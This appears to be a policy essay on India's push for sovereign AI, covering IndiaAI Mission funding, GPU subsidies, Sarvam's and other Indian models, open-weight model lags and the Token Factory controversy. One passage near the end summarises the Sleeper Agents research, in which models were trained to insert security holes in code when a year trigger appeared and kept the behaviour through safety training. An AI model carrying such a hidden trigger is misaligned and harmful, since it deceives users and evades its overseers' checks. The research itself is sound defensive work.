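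This is an inference, and not everyone agrees with it. The ICRIER-Prosus Centre, an Indian research centre, described India as rich in talent and short of capital in a 2026 report covered by Republic World's *Why India Receives Only 1% Of Global Private Investment In AI?* That description fits the country's AI industry as a whole, which includes thousands of companies that need programmers more than researchers. It would also fit an attempt to stay at the frontier, which costs billions of dollars a year, and no Indian investor has come close to paying that much.

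Bernstein is right to call the gap structural, in the sense that Indian companies have been reluctant to fund research for decades and one grant won't change that. Data is the weakest part of its explanation. If data were the main obstacle, India would have to build a rival to Google or WhatsApp before it could build a competitive model. Researchers, by contrast, can move to India in a few months if someone there offers them the work.

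## What India's public programme has built

India was already funding its own models before Bernstein's June warning. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore (103.72 billion) rupees, then worth about $1.2 billion. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, listed "tech sovereignty" among the programme's aims. By July 2026 the Mission was supporting 20 proposals for foundation models, and several of the teams had released something.

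### The budget

The Mission has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which is in charge of the Mission, listed their budgets for the upper house of Parliament in December 2024 in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

| Budget line | Crore rupees | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (foundation models) | 1,971 | 19.0% |
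| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Training and fellowships | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1.0% |

According to the JGU summary, Bernstein said that less than 20% of the budget goes towards foundation models. The Innovation Centre's 19% share confirms this. But training a model also requires chips, which are funded from the computing line. Model builders have so far received about 83% of the computing subsidies. If the rest of that line were divided the same way, they would receive about 56% of the Mission's budget in total. Bernstein's figure is therefore accurate for the budget line assigned to foundation models, but it probably greatly understates the priority they receive.

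The Mission has also been slow to spend. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that it spent only 19 crore rupees in its first financial year. The government budgeted 2,000 crore for the second year, later cut that estimate to 800 crore, and budgeted 1,000 crore for the third. The three years total about 1,820 crore, or 17.5% of the five-year total. The government would have to spend more than 8,500 crore in the remaining two years to use up the rest.

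### How a proposal becomes a model

The ministry invited proposals for foundation models in January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. It had received 506 by the end of April. NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance agency, records that the Mission chose Sarvam AI first, on 26 April, and then Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan.AI. Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI* reported that the start-ups were supposed to rank among the world's top five in their sectors. The list later grew to 12 teams and then to 20, about 4% of the number of proposals received by April 2025.

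The ministers described the 20 models slightly differently. In July, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told the lower house that they were 12 large language models and eight small ones (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). In an August reply, his deputy, Jitin Prasada, called the first 12 "large multimodal models", which also handle images, sound or video (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). Neither label fits every project, since Gnani has built a speech model and Avataar AI a video generator, while Sarvam's two main models take only text.

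A chosen team gets most of its help as computing time. The government signs up private data-centre companies, which rent GPUs to approved users through a government portal, and it pays part of the bill. It does not own most of the chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported 14 such companies in October, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. The scheme now has more than 38,000 GPUs, according to *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). Earlier, when the companies had promised 34,333, Outlook Business found that only about 17,374 were installed and working.

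Users pay around 65 rupees per GPU-hour, or 70 US cents, according to Business Standard (2026). DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour when it calculated the cost of V3.

Accounts of the subsidy for model builders differ. The government's press office, PIB, says it covers up to 25% of computing costs. An unnamed person quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* said that foundation models get 100% and other work gets 40%. Yet Sarvam's subsidy, by the same outlet's figures, was 98.68 crore rupees on a bill of 246.71 crore, or 40%.

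The state's return may explain some of this. Sarvam gave the government convertible debentures, which are debt that turns into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing the Economic Times, reports that they are expected to become 1–2% of the company at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. The 40% subsidy on Sarvam's computing bill is about $11 million, or 0.7% of that valuation, and the whole bill is about $27 million, or 1.8%. The state may be covering the entire bill, giving 40% outright and taking shares for the rest, but the conversion terms could also explain why the expected stake is larger than the subsidy alone would buy.

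The teams keep the intellectual property in their models. Sarvam released the weights of its two main models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and change them. The public can download them from AIKosh, the Mission's library of models and data.

### Who got the GPU-hours

According to both replies to Parliament, the Mission had supported 237 projects and approved 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours of computing. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so India had approved enough for about 3.3 such runs. An equal split would give each project about 39,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would use up in about 19 hours.

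The Mission has committed most of its subsidies to organisations that build foundation models. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, an essay by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals on the government's portal up to 8 October 2026. Nine companies and institutions that build foundation models had 16 of the approvals and 1,058 crore of the 1,275 crore rupees committed in subsidies, about 83%. Government departments and state-owned companies had another 12.5%. Researchers, students and fellows shared 0.8%, and some of the researchers got only 18 rupees.

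These sums are hard to reconcile with the hours reported to Parliament. Dividing 1,275 crore rupees by 9.318 million hours gives a subsidy of about 1,370 rupees ($15) an hour. If users pay 65 rupees after a 40% subsidy, the full price is only about 110 rupees. The Mission approved more projects between August and October, but that would hardly explain a twelvefold difference. Sarvam's allocation is also hard to reconcile with the reported hours, because the 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips it received through the data-centre company Yotta would, running continuously, use 9.318 million GPU-hours in 95 days.

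The figure given to Parliament probably leaves out some large blocks of chips reserved for model builders. If so, India has been more generous than the comparison with DeepSeek suggests. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, 1,058 crore rupees would buy about 57 million hours, or 20 times what V3's final training run used.

Sarvam had received 98.68 crore rupees, nearly all of the roughly 112 crore the scheme had paid out, when Outlook Business reported its share. Since then BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, seems to have overtaken it. *From Proposals to Products*, by the research institute IMPRI, calls BharatGen the largest beneficiary, with 900 to 988.6 crore, and classes the money as a computing subsidy. The upper figure can't be right if it is all computing subsidy, because together with Sarvam's share it would exceed the 1,058 crore that ThePrint counted for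 all nine builders. The lower figure would leave about 60 crore for the other seven.

### Sarvam's two large models

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023. One of its early models, Sarvam-1, had about two billion parameters. The company adapted a later one, Sarvam-M, from Mistral Small, a French model. It announced Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B at a government summit in Delhi in February 2026. It trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on the Mission's chips.

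Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the design of two models. Like DeepSeek's V3, both are mixtures of experts. They have 128 experts in each layer that uses them. The 30B activates 2.4 billion parameters for each token, and the 105B activates 10.3 billion. As a model generates text, it stores a record of every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation. The 105B compresses that record with a technique DeepSeek invented. Sarvam also corrects uneven use of the experts with an adjustable bias, much as DeepSeek does.

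For reinforcement learning, Sarvam used a version of DeepSeek's method, which rewards a model's above-average attempts at a question. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. Sarvam therefore removed questions that earlier versions of the model always or never solved, and allowed more attempts at those the model sometimes solved. The company could do all this within about a year of being selected partly because DeepSeek had published so much.

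Sarvam trained the 30B on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B on 12 trillion. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 operations

105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 operations

Together, Sarvam's models needed about 30% as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek's V3 and a tenth as much as its V4-Pro. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, that comes to about 800,000 GPU-hours, or eight days on 4,096 GPUs. Sarvam's chips may well have run at half that speed, and the company also needed them for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Even so, the estimate suggests that Sarvam had enough computing time to train larger models.

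### How good they are

Sarvam reported that its 105B model beat GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size, on 13 of 14 tests. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-4.5-Air higher in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026). The table also includes gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Test | Who reported it | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B |
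|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | Sarvam | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| AIME 25 (mathematics) | Sarvam | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | Sarvam | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |

The 30B did worse against its peers. It scored 12 on the same index. Four open-weight models of about the same size scored between 17 and 30, though they activate more parameters for each token. Sarvam-M had scored 8.

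Sarvam chose which tests to publish, and many of them are mathematics problems and short programs of the kind it trained for. Artificial Analysis found the models weakest at longer technical work. On TerminalBench Hard, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, the 105B succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Both Sarvam models also tended to guess when they didn't know something, and one of the tests penalises wrong answers. The guessing would worry the Pune hospital more than a low score in mathematics. On a group of tests of agents, the 105B scored 25 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 21.

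These comparisons favour Sarvam in one respect, because GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120B were about half a year old when its models appeared. Sarvam also compared its 105B model with a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. The 105B scored slightly higher in competition mathematics but lower in general knowledge, science questions and software repair. So on its own figures, Sarvam was roughly nine months behind DeepSeek in February 2026, though its model had used less than a quarter of the pretraining compute.

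Newer open-weight models have come out since then, and Artificial Analysis has changed its index. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* lists the 105B model at $0.04 per million tokens but gives it no score on the new index. By August, only two of the 257 models on sale worldwide were Indian, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), whose full headline also calls Indian AI the weakest.

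Sarvam makes a stronger claim for Indian languages. It wrote 110 questions in English and translated them into all 22 languages recognised by India's constitution. Each translation was tested in the language's own script and in the Roman letters that many Indians use in text messages, for a total of 4,840 versions. Google's Gemini 3 compared Sarvam's answers with those of other models, judging fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. The 105B won 90% of these comparisons on average, and 84% of those in science, mathematics and programming.

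A margin that large probably reflects a real advantage. But Sarvam designed the test, and two of its four criteria concern the answer's language more than its content. The questions were also first written in English, so they are a weak test of how well the model understands an Indian court judgment or a Marathi joke.

Foreign developers are working on the same weakness. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes Nvidia's open models, covers an extra stage of training on Indian languages. It reports that Nvidia's team produced about 2.8 trillion tokens of translated text in 22 languages, which other developers can use. Sarvam could use it too, but an advantage based on the scarcity of Hindi and Tamil text will shrink as such text becomes plentiful.

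### Customers and revenue

Sarvam's products handle more than two million conversations and ten million software requests a day, according to company figures cited in Dhruvaraj (2026), *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* Its technology runs voice services for Aadhaar in ten languages, and SBI Life Insurance is introducing Sarvam's conversational agents for 80 million customers. Much of this work depends more on speech and document models than on its 105B model.

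Revenue rose thirtyfold in the year to March 2026, from 1.5 crore rupees to 45.1 crore (about $5 million). In the following three months, Indians spent 62.2 crore on Anthropic's Claude app and 112.8 crore on ChatGPT, which had 330 million monthly users in India in May.

Sarvam has received more money from investors than from customers. Investors have put in about $349 million since 2023, with HCLTech leading the latest round. That would pay for a laboratory on DeepSeek's scale for about five years, at the $66 million a year estimated earlier. HCLTech's investment also weakens the argument that Indian IT companies will not fund research, although it came only after the state had paid for chips and Sarvam had shown that it could train a model.

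### BharatGen, Soket, ZenteiQ and Chariot

BharatGen's models are much smaller than Sarvam 105B. Its first, PARAM-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on Hindi and English text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a separate Tamil model, describes the successor, Param2, as a mixture of experts with 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active. Param2 covers English and all 22 recognised languages, and can use other software, for example to look something up. According to IMPRI, BharatGen plans to work up to a trillion-parameter model. If BharatGen has in fact received nine times as much support as Sarvam's first grant, it has yet to deliver most of what that money was meant to fund.

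On 4 November 2026 the Mission released models from two more teams. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes EKA-1, from Soket, as an open model for mathematics, programming and agents in 22 Indian languages and English. Soket's chief executive said the model suited banking and cybersecurity. The Mission had selected Soket to build a model with 120 billion parameters, but the launch report does not state EKA-1's size.

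ZenteiQ's Dhīr models, with two billion and five billion parameters, are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. They can answer questions from a set of documents, which could be useful to a soldier or a factory engineer in a place with poor coverage. No foreign government could switch off a model running on the user's phone. Bernstein advises India to specialise, and Dhīr is closer to that advice than the larger models are.

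On 26 November the ministry launched Chariot-1, a language model with a text-to-speech companion. Its developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, was among the first four companies selected. Those four were originally listed as Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan.AI, so Chariot is presumably Gan.AI under a new name.

Chariot's most original idea is a tokenizer that converts 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts into a shared alphabet of 350 letters. Hindi and Bengali have many words in common but write them in different scripts, so a model ordinarily processes them as unrelated strings of characters. The shared alphabet makes these words look alike, which lets the model apply what it learns in one language to another. According to company results reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Indian text took up to 2.5 times fewer tokens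 than with OpenAI's tokenizer, and the model performed 5–8% better on Indian languages for the same compute.

The biggest savings probably come in languages that OpenAI tokenizes inefficiently. In OpenAI's example, Hindi already needed only 1.3 times as many tokens as English, so a 2.5-fold saving would mean Hindi needed about half as many tokens as English. Chariot has published the method as open source, so other Indian developers can use it even if Chariot-1 turns out to be mediocre. Neither launch report includes scores that would allow a comparison with current open-weight models.

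### Spread too thinly, or given to favourites

Bernstein criticised the Mission in September 2025, nine months before its better-known warning. Its analysts wrote that the fund was "spread thinly across a handful of startups" and "barely registers globally" (Aryan, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges*). Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan make almost the opposite objection. They accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate priority, but they think committees are choosing champions while smaller companies and independent researchers struggle to get chips. They also think India needs companies that sell security, testing and other services around AI, and that it has very few.

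Both complaints are partly right. Nine builders have 83% of the subsidies, which is concentrated by Indian standards. But their 1,058 crore rupees (about $115 million) averages $13 million each, and a frugal laboratory needs about five times that average every year. The money is spread thin for producing one Indian DeepSeek, though the split looks more sensible if India also wants a speech model, a video model and a phone-sized model for engineers. Bernstein's later advice to build domain-specific models would spread the money further, so its two reports are in tension.

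The government defends the programme's breadth. When the second group of companies was chosen in 2025, Vaishnaw, according to NeGD, called shared computing "a very important principle of democratizing technology". Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said at the November launch that EKA-1 and Dhīr showed "multi-layered progress", from models for everyday devices to models for large companies.

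The argument about favourites intensified in late November, when Sarvam began selling access to Chinese open-weight models. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), a Hindi report, includes the government's reply that its support was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam had not misused it. Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on chips it bought with private money.

Sahdev instead criticises the Mission for subsidising computing power, the one ingredient that gets cheaper every year anyway, while spending under 2% of its budget on datasets, which do not. His argument against subsidising computing power is persuasive over a decade, but less so for a company that has to release a model this year. Data has also not been the main obstacle to general-purpose models in India.

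The more serious gap is in research. India is short of people who have trained large models. By July, the Mission had awarded 686 fellowships to students from undergraduate to doctoral level. An academic testing a new training method needs a few thousand GPU-hours and has to compete for 0.8% of the subsidy. Indian engineers are now most likely to get experience training large models at Sarvam and BharatGen, which is a reason to value both beyond their scores.

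### South Korea's knockout competition

South Korea began a similar programme in 2025 and organised it as a contest. That August, its science ministry chose five teams, led by the internet company Naver, the telecoms operator SK Telecom, LG's AI laboratory, the games company NC and the start-up Upstage. The ministry gave them chips and data, and set a target of 95% of the leading foreign models' performance. It planned to test the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained, whereas India has expanded its programme from four teams to 20.

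The ministry announced its first results in January 2026 and dropped two teams, NC and Naver. NC had the lowest score. Naver's model did well on the tests, but it used the image-reading component of Alibaba's Qwen, including the trained weights, and the ministry ruled that it was not an independent Korean model. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and in February the ministry added another start-up, Motif Technologies.

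LG's entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters and activates 23 billion of them. LG announced that the model had scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index in January. Sarvam 105B scored 18 on that index in April. SK Telecom's model had 519 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as Sarvam's.

The contest only partly explains this. LG had been training large models since 2021 and had a research laboratory for the work, which India's IT companies lacked. India could copy the tests more easily than it could build up that experience. If the Mission published independently run scores for all 20 teams on the same benchmarks, the government would know which teams deserved the next block of chips.

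### Plans for something bigger

*How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer*, in Outlook Business, described a plan, reported in 2025, to double the Mission's budget. In October 2026 Business Standard still put the budget at the original ₹10,372 crore. Most of that is unspent, so the government could pay for much larger models without approving a second phase.

India also has the Research, Development and Innovation Fund, which has one lakh crore rupees (about $11 billion) to lend or invest over six years in fields that include energy, biotechnology and AI. The Takshashila Institution puts the fund's 2026-27 budget at 20,000 crore rupees, 20 times the Mission's, although the government cut the previous year's estimate from 20,000 crore to 3,000 crore.

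Sarvam is already working on a model with more than a trillion parameters. It has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model of that size, would take about 7.9 million GPU-hours at V3's training speed. A cluster like the 4,096 H100s that the Mission allotted to Sarvam could finish that in roughly 80 days if the run went smoothly. No Indian team has yet attempted a pretraining run a tenth as large.

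## How much control downloaded models and imported chips give

The Pune hospital's developer can download a foreign open-weight model, install it on machines in India and connect the chatbot to that copy, rather than rent an American model or wait for an Indian one. In November 2026 Sarvam began selling Indian companies access to Chinese models that it runs this way. Many Indians asked why a company with state backing to build Indian models was selling access to Chinese ones.

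### A copy that nobody can recall

The hospital can run a downloaded model without the maker's permission or an internet connection. Nobody can retire the hospital's copy, whereas the maker of a hosted model can retire a version that a customer has spent months testing in Marathi.

Patients' questions can stay in the country too. In November, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said the government uses open-weight models internally so that "the data does not leak out of the country", according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026).

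Running the best of these models takes a lot of hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on Artificial Analysis' index, the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the top model, and the best that runs on one GPU scores 23 points below. A small model may be enough to book appointments, but a hospital that wants a stronger one will probably pay an Indian host to run it, and another company will then handle its patients' questions.

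A company that hosts models in India can lose data as easily as one in California. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground marketplaces now sell prompts and replies taken from such companies for about $1,000 a terabyte (roughly 250 billion tokens, at four bytes each). Some of the data contains access tokens for software accounts and the internet addresses of core banking systems. The two also say that India has no mature security standard for these hosts. Indian developers may already be wary, since 39% of the South Asian developers in Mozilla's survey named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, compared with 26% worldwide.

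### What the download leaves out

The hospital's copy never improves, and the maker decides whether to publish the next version. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but tends to withhold those of its largest ones. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* reported that the company had launched Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba says rivals the best American models. Alibaba did not release the model's weights.

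India has other suppliers for now. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. India would stop getting new models only if companies in both China and the United States all stopped publishing them. They could stop without a government order, because a company that catches up with the leaders has less reason to give its best model away.

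A download also doesn't show how the maker trained the model. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail but not the 33 trillion tokens it trained the model on. An Indian team can fine-tune such a model, but it can't correct a mistake in the original training and run it again. It could do that with a Swiss model that Mozilla describes, because the public consortium that trained it on public supercomputers released everything.

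A downloaded model also carries whatever its maker put into it. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese model may well give Beijing's view of Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India governs and China claims. Testers can find this sort of bias by asking the obvious questions, and fine-tuning can reduce it.

A deliberately hidden fault is much harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One method, which trained the models on prompts designed to provoke the unsafe behaviour, mainly taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely. This laboratory experiment is no evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot has done anything similar,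 but it suggests that an Indian bank can't rule out a hidden fault by testing a downloaded model for a month.

### Three months behind, or ten

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models trailed proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, it took the score on an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time and found the first day a public proprietary model had reached that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

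Open models were only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That lag grows each day until someone publishes a better open model, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer than they usually are. On their release days, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95.

These scores also roughly indicate how much India could have lost under the June order. Fable 5 never reached 337, so Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on this index. Even if Washington had kept the order permanently, an Indian company could have downloaded a higher-scoring model less than five months after Fable 5's release.

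Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla calculates 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tests, a disadvantage for the Indian agencies that wanted Mythos. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a client's unfamiliar software.

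On METR's trend, a model three months behind can do tasks of about 15 hours, and one ten months behind about four hours. An Indian IT company should care a lot about which figure is right for its own work. It can find out fairly cheaply by running both kinds of model on a few old projects.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 nearly matched one of OpenAI's models on command-line tasks. But on professional tasks graded by experts, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. That difference would matter to a hospital that wanted a model to search a patient's entire history.

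Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says they are perpetually catching up. Once open models can do a task, they make it much cheaper, but by then the best proprietary models can do something more valuable. The appointment chatbot only needs a cheap way to do a task that open models can already do. TCS also needs the best proprietary models, because its clients set their discounts by what the newest model can do.

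Even so, a Chinese model that is three or four months behind is well ahead of anything an Indian company has released. It is the obvious fallback for a firm that suddenly loses its American models. If a generation lasts a year, it is also a much better fallback than Bernstein implies by putting the gap at "one or two generations".

### A quarter of the price

Newspapers reported Bernstein's warning at about the same time as a note from another brokerage, Jefferies, on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Das reports that Jefferies called it another "DeepSeek moment". Jefferies judged the model close to Anthropic's leading models and estimated that it cost about a quarter as much per token.

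Price per token is an incomplete measure of cost, because makers also charge for the tokens a model generates while reasoning. If GLM-5.2 needs twice as many tokens as the American model to finish a job, it costs half as much, not a quarter. The discount on the best open models has also shrunk. By September, Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's. In August, DeepSeek more than doubled its output price, which Mozilla records as the first rise in an open model's list price. An Indian company that runs its own copy of a DeepSeek model avoids that increase but has to pay for chips and electricity.

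Jefferies expected businesses to choose cheap models, and cited OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they pick. In the week to 21 June, Chinese models processed 21.37 trillion tokens there and the leading American ones 5.76 trillion. That ratio of almost four to one overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, while a large bank is more likely to buy directly from Anthropic or through its usual cloud company.

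### The Token Factory dispute

On 17 November Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence". He compared this with the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth, and warned that the country could become a digital colony. The same day, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), his company said in a blog post that it had opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to its own and other companies' models. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) had reported the same warning in October.

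*Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) dates the launch a day earlier and reports eight models on offer. Six were Chinese, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The other two were Sarvam 105B and Google's Gemma.

Token Factory runs all of them on GPUs in India. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) reports that the system stores its processing of repeated text, such as the Pune hospital's instructions about what the chatbot must never advise. Customers reach every model through the same interface, which copies OpenAI's. The hospital's developer could therefore move from an OpenAI model to a Chinese one by changing an address and a model name, but would still have to repeat the tests in Marathi.

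The prices in Sarvam's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* are introductory and run to the end of 2026. Sarvam has also listed prices for an older DeepSeek model and GLM-5.2. The last column below is an estimate for the hospital, assuming each conversation takes 5,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output. All prices are in rupees.

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Stored input, per million | Output, per million | 10,000 conversations |
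|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 0.25 | 55 | 975 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19.8 | 0.63 | 59.4 | 1,287 |
| GLM-5.2 | 128.1 | 23.79 | 402.6 | 8,418 |

At these prices the model is a trivial expense for a hospital, even the dearest of the three.

The backlash came from people who had seen Sarvam as India's answer to DeepSeek and were angry to find it selling access to DeepSeek's models. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg story, traces the anger to Sarvam's support from the IndiaAI Mission. Bordoloi is mostly sympathetic to Sarvam, but he accepts the complaint that public money was, in a way, subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. He also mentions worries about the security of Chinese models.

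Sarvam's founders denied the claim about public money, saying the company had used the subsidised chips to train Sarvam 105B and that investors had paid for the separate chips used for Token Factory. Pratyush Kumar, the other co-founder, told Bloomberg that building models takes a lot of capital and that selling tokens would help pay for it. Raghavan argued that using any model hosted on someone else's servers abroad puts data at risk, so Indians "pay for the tokens and then double-pay with their own data".

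The commercial argument holds up. Sarvam said it was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If 60% of those are stored input, 30% new input and 10% output, they would bring in about 44 lakh rupees a day at the introductory prices, or roughly 160 crore a year. That is three and a half times Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2026. The true figure could be much lower if Sarvam gives discounts or uses many of those tokens in its own products, and spending on chips and electricity would take up a large part of the revenue.

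Krishnan responded for the government on 25 November, saying that "based on what Sarvam has told us", the ministry saw no misuse of the support. He added that AI companies need revenue, that other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar offers, and that the government would keep supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model. His wording suggests that the ministry accepted the company's account, and he did not mention an audit.

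He was probably right all the same. The state paid for Indian models, and Sarvam delivered two large ones that anyone can download. The training subsidy could have left Sarvam with more private money to spend on Token Factory, but that is true of any grant to a company with more than one product. A stronger objection is that Sarvam now earns money whenever a customer picks DeepSeek, and its managers will have to decide each year how much to spend on a model of their own that may sell less.

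Token Factory addresses half of Raghavan's complaint about the digital colony. It keeps Indian data in India, but the models still come from Hangzhou and Beijing. In June, after Washington cut off Fable 5, Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026) took its headline from Sarvam's chief executive. Token Factory's customers have access, which is less durable than Sarvam's copy. Sarvam can keep and modify that copy, but it can't make the next DeepSeek model. Raghavan had asked for more in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), where he wanted India to invest in its own models, computing and talent.

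The government may soon have to decide whether a foreign model on an Indian server counts as foreign. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported a week before the launch that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. A downloaded Kimi would be safe for an air force worried about being cut off, but among the worst choices for one worried about hidden faults.

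### An Indian model on American chips

Sarvam 105B is an Indian model built almost entirely on American technology. Nvidia, which presents Sarvam as a customer, says the company uses H100 chips, the network that connects them, training datasets, software libraries for building and running models, and a cloud service. Six days after the Anthropic order, Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) pointed to India's wider dependence on foreign computing power, software frameworks and platforms.

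An embargo on chips would work differently from the June order. It would stop new deliveries but leave India the GPUs it already has. Asianet Newsable reports that the IndiaAI Mission had signed up 38,000 GPUs, and in January 2026 Business Standard reported a plan to add another 12,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B100 and B200 chips. If Washington banned exports tomorrow, India would lose the planned chips but keep however many of the 38,000 its data centres had already installed. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and it opposes proposals to add one.

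In practice, the 38,000 GPUs in that stock can't all work together, because they are of several kinds and 14 companies keep them in different places. If they could, at the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, they would perform 10^26 operations in about three months, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Sarvam's block of 4,096 H100s alone would be enough for a model of V4-Pro's size, even under an embargo.

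The damage would come slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 38,000 would fall to about 29,000 in five years. The growth of other countries' chip stocks would matter more. The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would grow elevenfold in two years while India's stood still. Indian laboratories could still train models of today's size, but laboratories abroad would by then consider those models small.

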